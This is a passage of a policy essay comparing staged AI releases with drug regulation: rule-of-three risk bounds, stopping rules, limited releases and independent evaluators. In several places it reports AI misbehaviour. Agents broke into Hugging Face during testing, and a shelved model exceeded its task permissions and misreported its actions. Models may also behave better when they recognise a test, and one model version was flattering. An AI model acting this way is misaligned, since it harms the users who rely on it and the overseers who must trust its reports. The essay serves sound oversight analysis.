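A developer can release a model to a small group first and widen access as evidence accumulates. Even the essay against an FDA for AI accepts early access for people who defend computer systems.

The rule of three shows how much this can help. Suppose a behaviour has not appeared in n conversations and the next stage has k times as many. At the rule's upper limit, we would expect

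(3/n) × (k × n) = 3k

cases in that stage. A developer that went from 10,000 clean test sessions straight to a billion conversations could therefore expect up to 300,000 cases. If it increased use tenfold at a time, it could expect no more than about 30 in the next stage, and could stop there if they appeared. Getting to a billion conversations would take five steps. With two weeks for each of the four limited stages, the wide release would come eight weeks later.

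The rule's usual assumptions have to hold, the harm has to appear within two weeks, and 30 cases of it have to be tolerable. Thirty cases might be tolerable if the model deleted files, but not if it helped someone release a contagious pathogen.

The developer should decide in advance what would make it stop, as Merck did in its RotaTeq trial. Otherwise, staff who want to continue can explain away each case as it arrives. Suppose the developer will accept a particular fault in 1 in 100,000 conversations, and a stage has a million conversations. At the acceptable rate, we would expect ten cases. If the developer withdraws the model at 16 cases, it will withdraw a model with the acceptable rate about 5% of the time and a model with double that rate about 84% of the time.

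Conditional drug approval resembles a staged AI release in some ways. In the European Union, a drug for an unmet medical need can go on sale with less evidence than usual if the company agrees to supply the rest later. The approval lasts a year, and the company has to apply to renew it. Patients may get treatment sooner, but with more uncertainty about the drug. Unlike a staged AI release, which limits the number of users, conditional approval may make the drug available to everyone with the disease. Early users of an AI model may also gain little if the previous model is nearly as good. Many drug companies have failed to finish collecting the evidence once they had customers, and AI companies may do the same.

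#### What recent limited releases tested

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to selected organisations, with access for paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model's strongest hacking abilities remained available only to a small group of trusted testers. A few days with selected organisations can reveal common faults and give defenders a head start, but cannot show how the model affects a lonely teenager over several months or reveal a rare behaviour that needs millions of conversations to appear.

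OpenAI also had evidence from a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. Astra produced about half as many warnings of more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The rule of three would put an upper limit of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of any behaviour that never appeared. But the tasks came from OpenAI's employees, who are unlike most of its customers.

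Early users may not have the same product as the public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that some early-access partners get models with weaker safeguards so they can measure the models' abilities and do defensive security work. Their experience helps show what the model can do, but it provides little evidence of how well the public version's safeguards work.

Restricting access does not prevent harm from a model that is still inside the company that made it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any release. OpenAI has since introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) goes further and says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's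 aspiration is for this documentation to be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Drug companies likewise need permission before giving a new drug to the first volunteer, not only before selling it.

### When a test finds something

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the tasks it had permission to do and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model was also more persistent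 in completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

A bad result is easier to interpret than a clean one. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a failure suggests that it behaves at least as badly in real use. The main alternative explanation is that the model took the test for a game and would have been more careful with real people.

The decision also fits the rule about weighing the harm of delay against the harm of release. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the newer model's improvements. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. A model that exceeds its permissions and misreports its actions could do considerable damage in a business that relies on it.

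A successor that passes the same tests deserves some extra suspicion, though. Suppose a test catches 70% of flawed versions, and a developer's corrections don't remove the flaw. After five versions, there is an 83% chance that at least one has passed (1 − 0.7^5, if the results are independent). The developer could then release that version in good faith. Developers can guard against this by saving some tests for the final version and publishing how many earlier versions failed. Nothing suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra passed in this way, but the risk grows each time a company corrects a model and tests it again.

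OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. Beaumont notes that OpenAI's announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over safety. The case shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a model because of an alignment test, but not how often developers would do so if they stood to lose a larger lead or faced less public attention.

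### Who should judge the tests?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 for rules like those for aircraft, with mandatory testing and a power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposed requiring each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Its Advanced AI Framework (2026) would also make developers disclose test results, risks and incidents, and hold them accountable to the government.

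An evaluator's judgement depends on what the company lets it see. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Even with this access, reviewers who mainly read a company's report and ask about it may never learn of a test that the report left out.

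Drug reviewers have deeper access than AI auditors. The FDA normally receives data on individual patients as well as the company's summaries, so its statisticians can repeat the analysis or try a different one. It can also send inspectors to clinics to compare the data with patients' medical records. AI auditors would have equivalent access if they received every test transcript, including those from abandoned tests and earlier versions, and were allowed to run new tests.

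In the autumn of 2026, Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside AI developers with access like an employee's, which is closer access than a regulator usually has to a drug company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. He wants a law to cover embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier.

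An evaluator embedded in the company could see problems that never reach a final report. At OpenAI, one might have heard testers say that the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions. They also need protection if their findings are unwelcome. If the company chooses them, pays them and can remove them, they have less freedom than an FDA reviewer, whose job does not depend on the drug company.

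Access is also of limited use without the authority to act on what it reveals. The FDA had the VIGOR results for 22 months before rofecoxib's label changed. An embedded evaluator who found a similar warning sign would need to know whom to tell, how soon that person must respond, and whether the release stops in the meantime.
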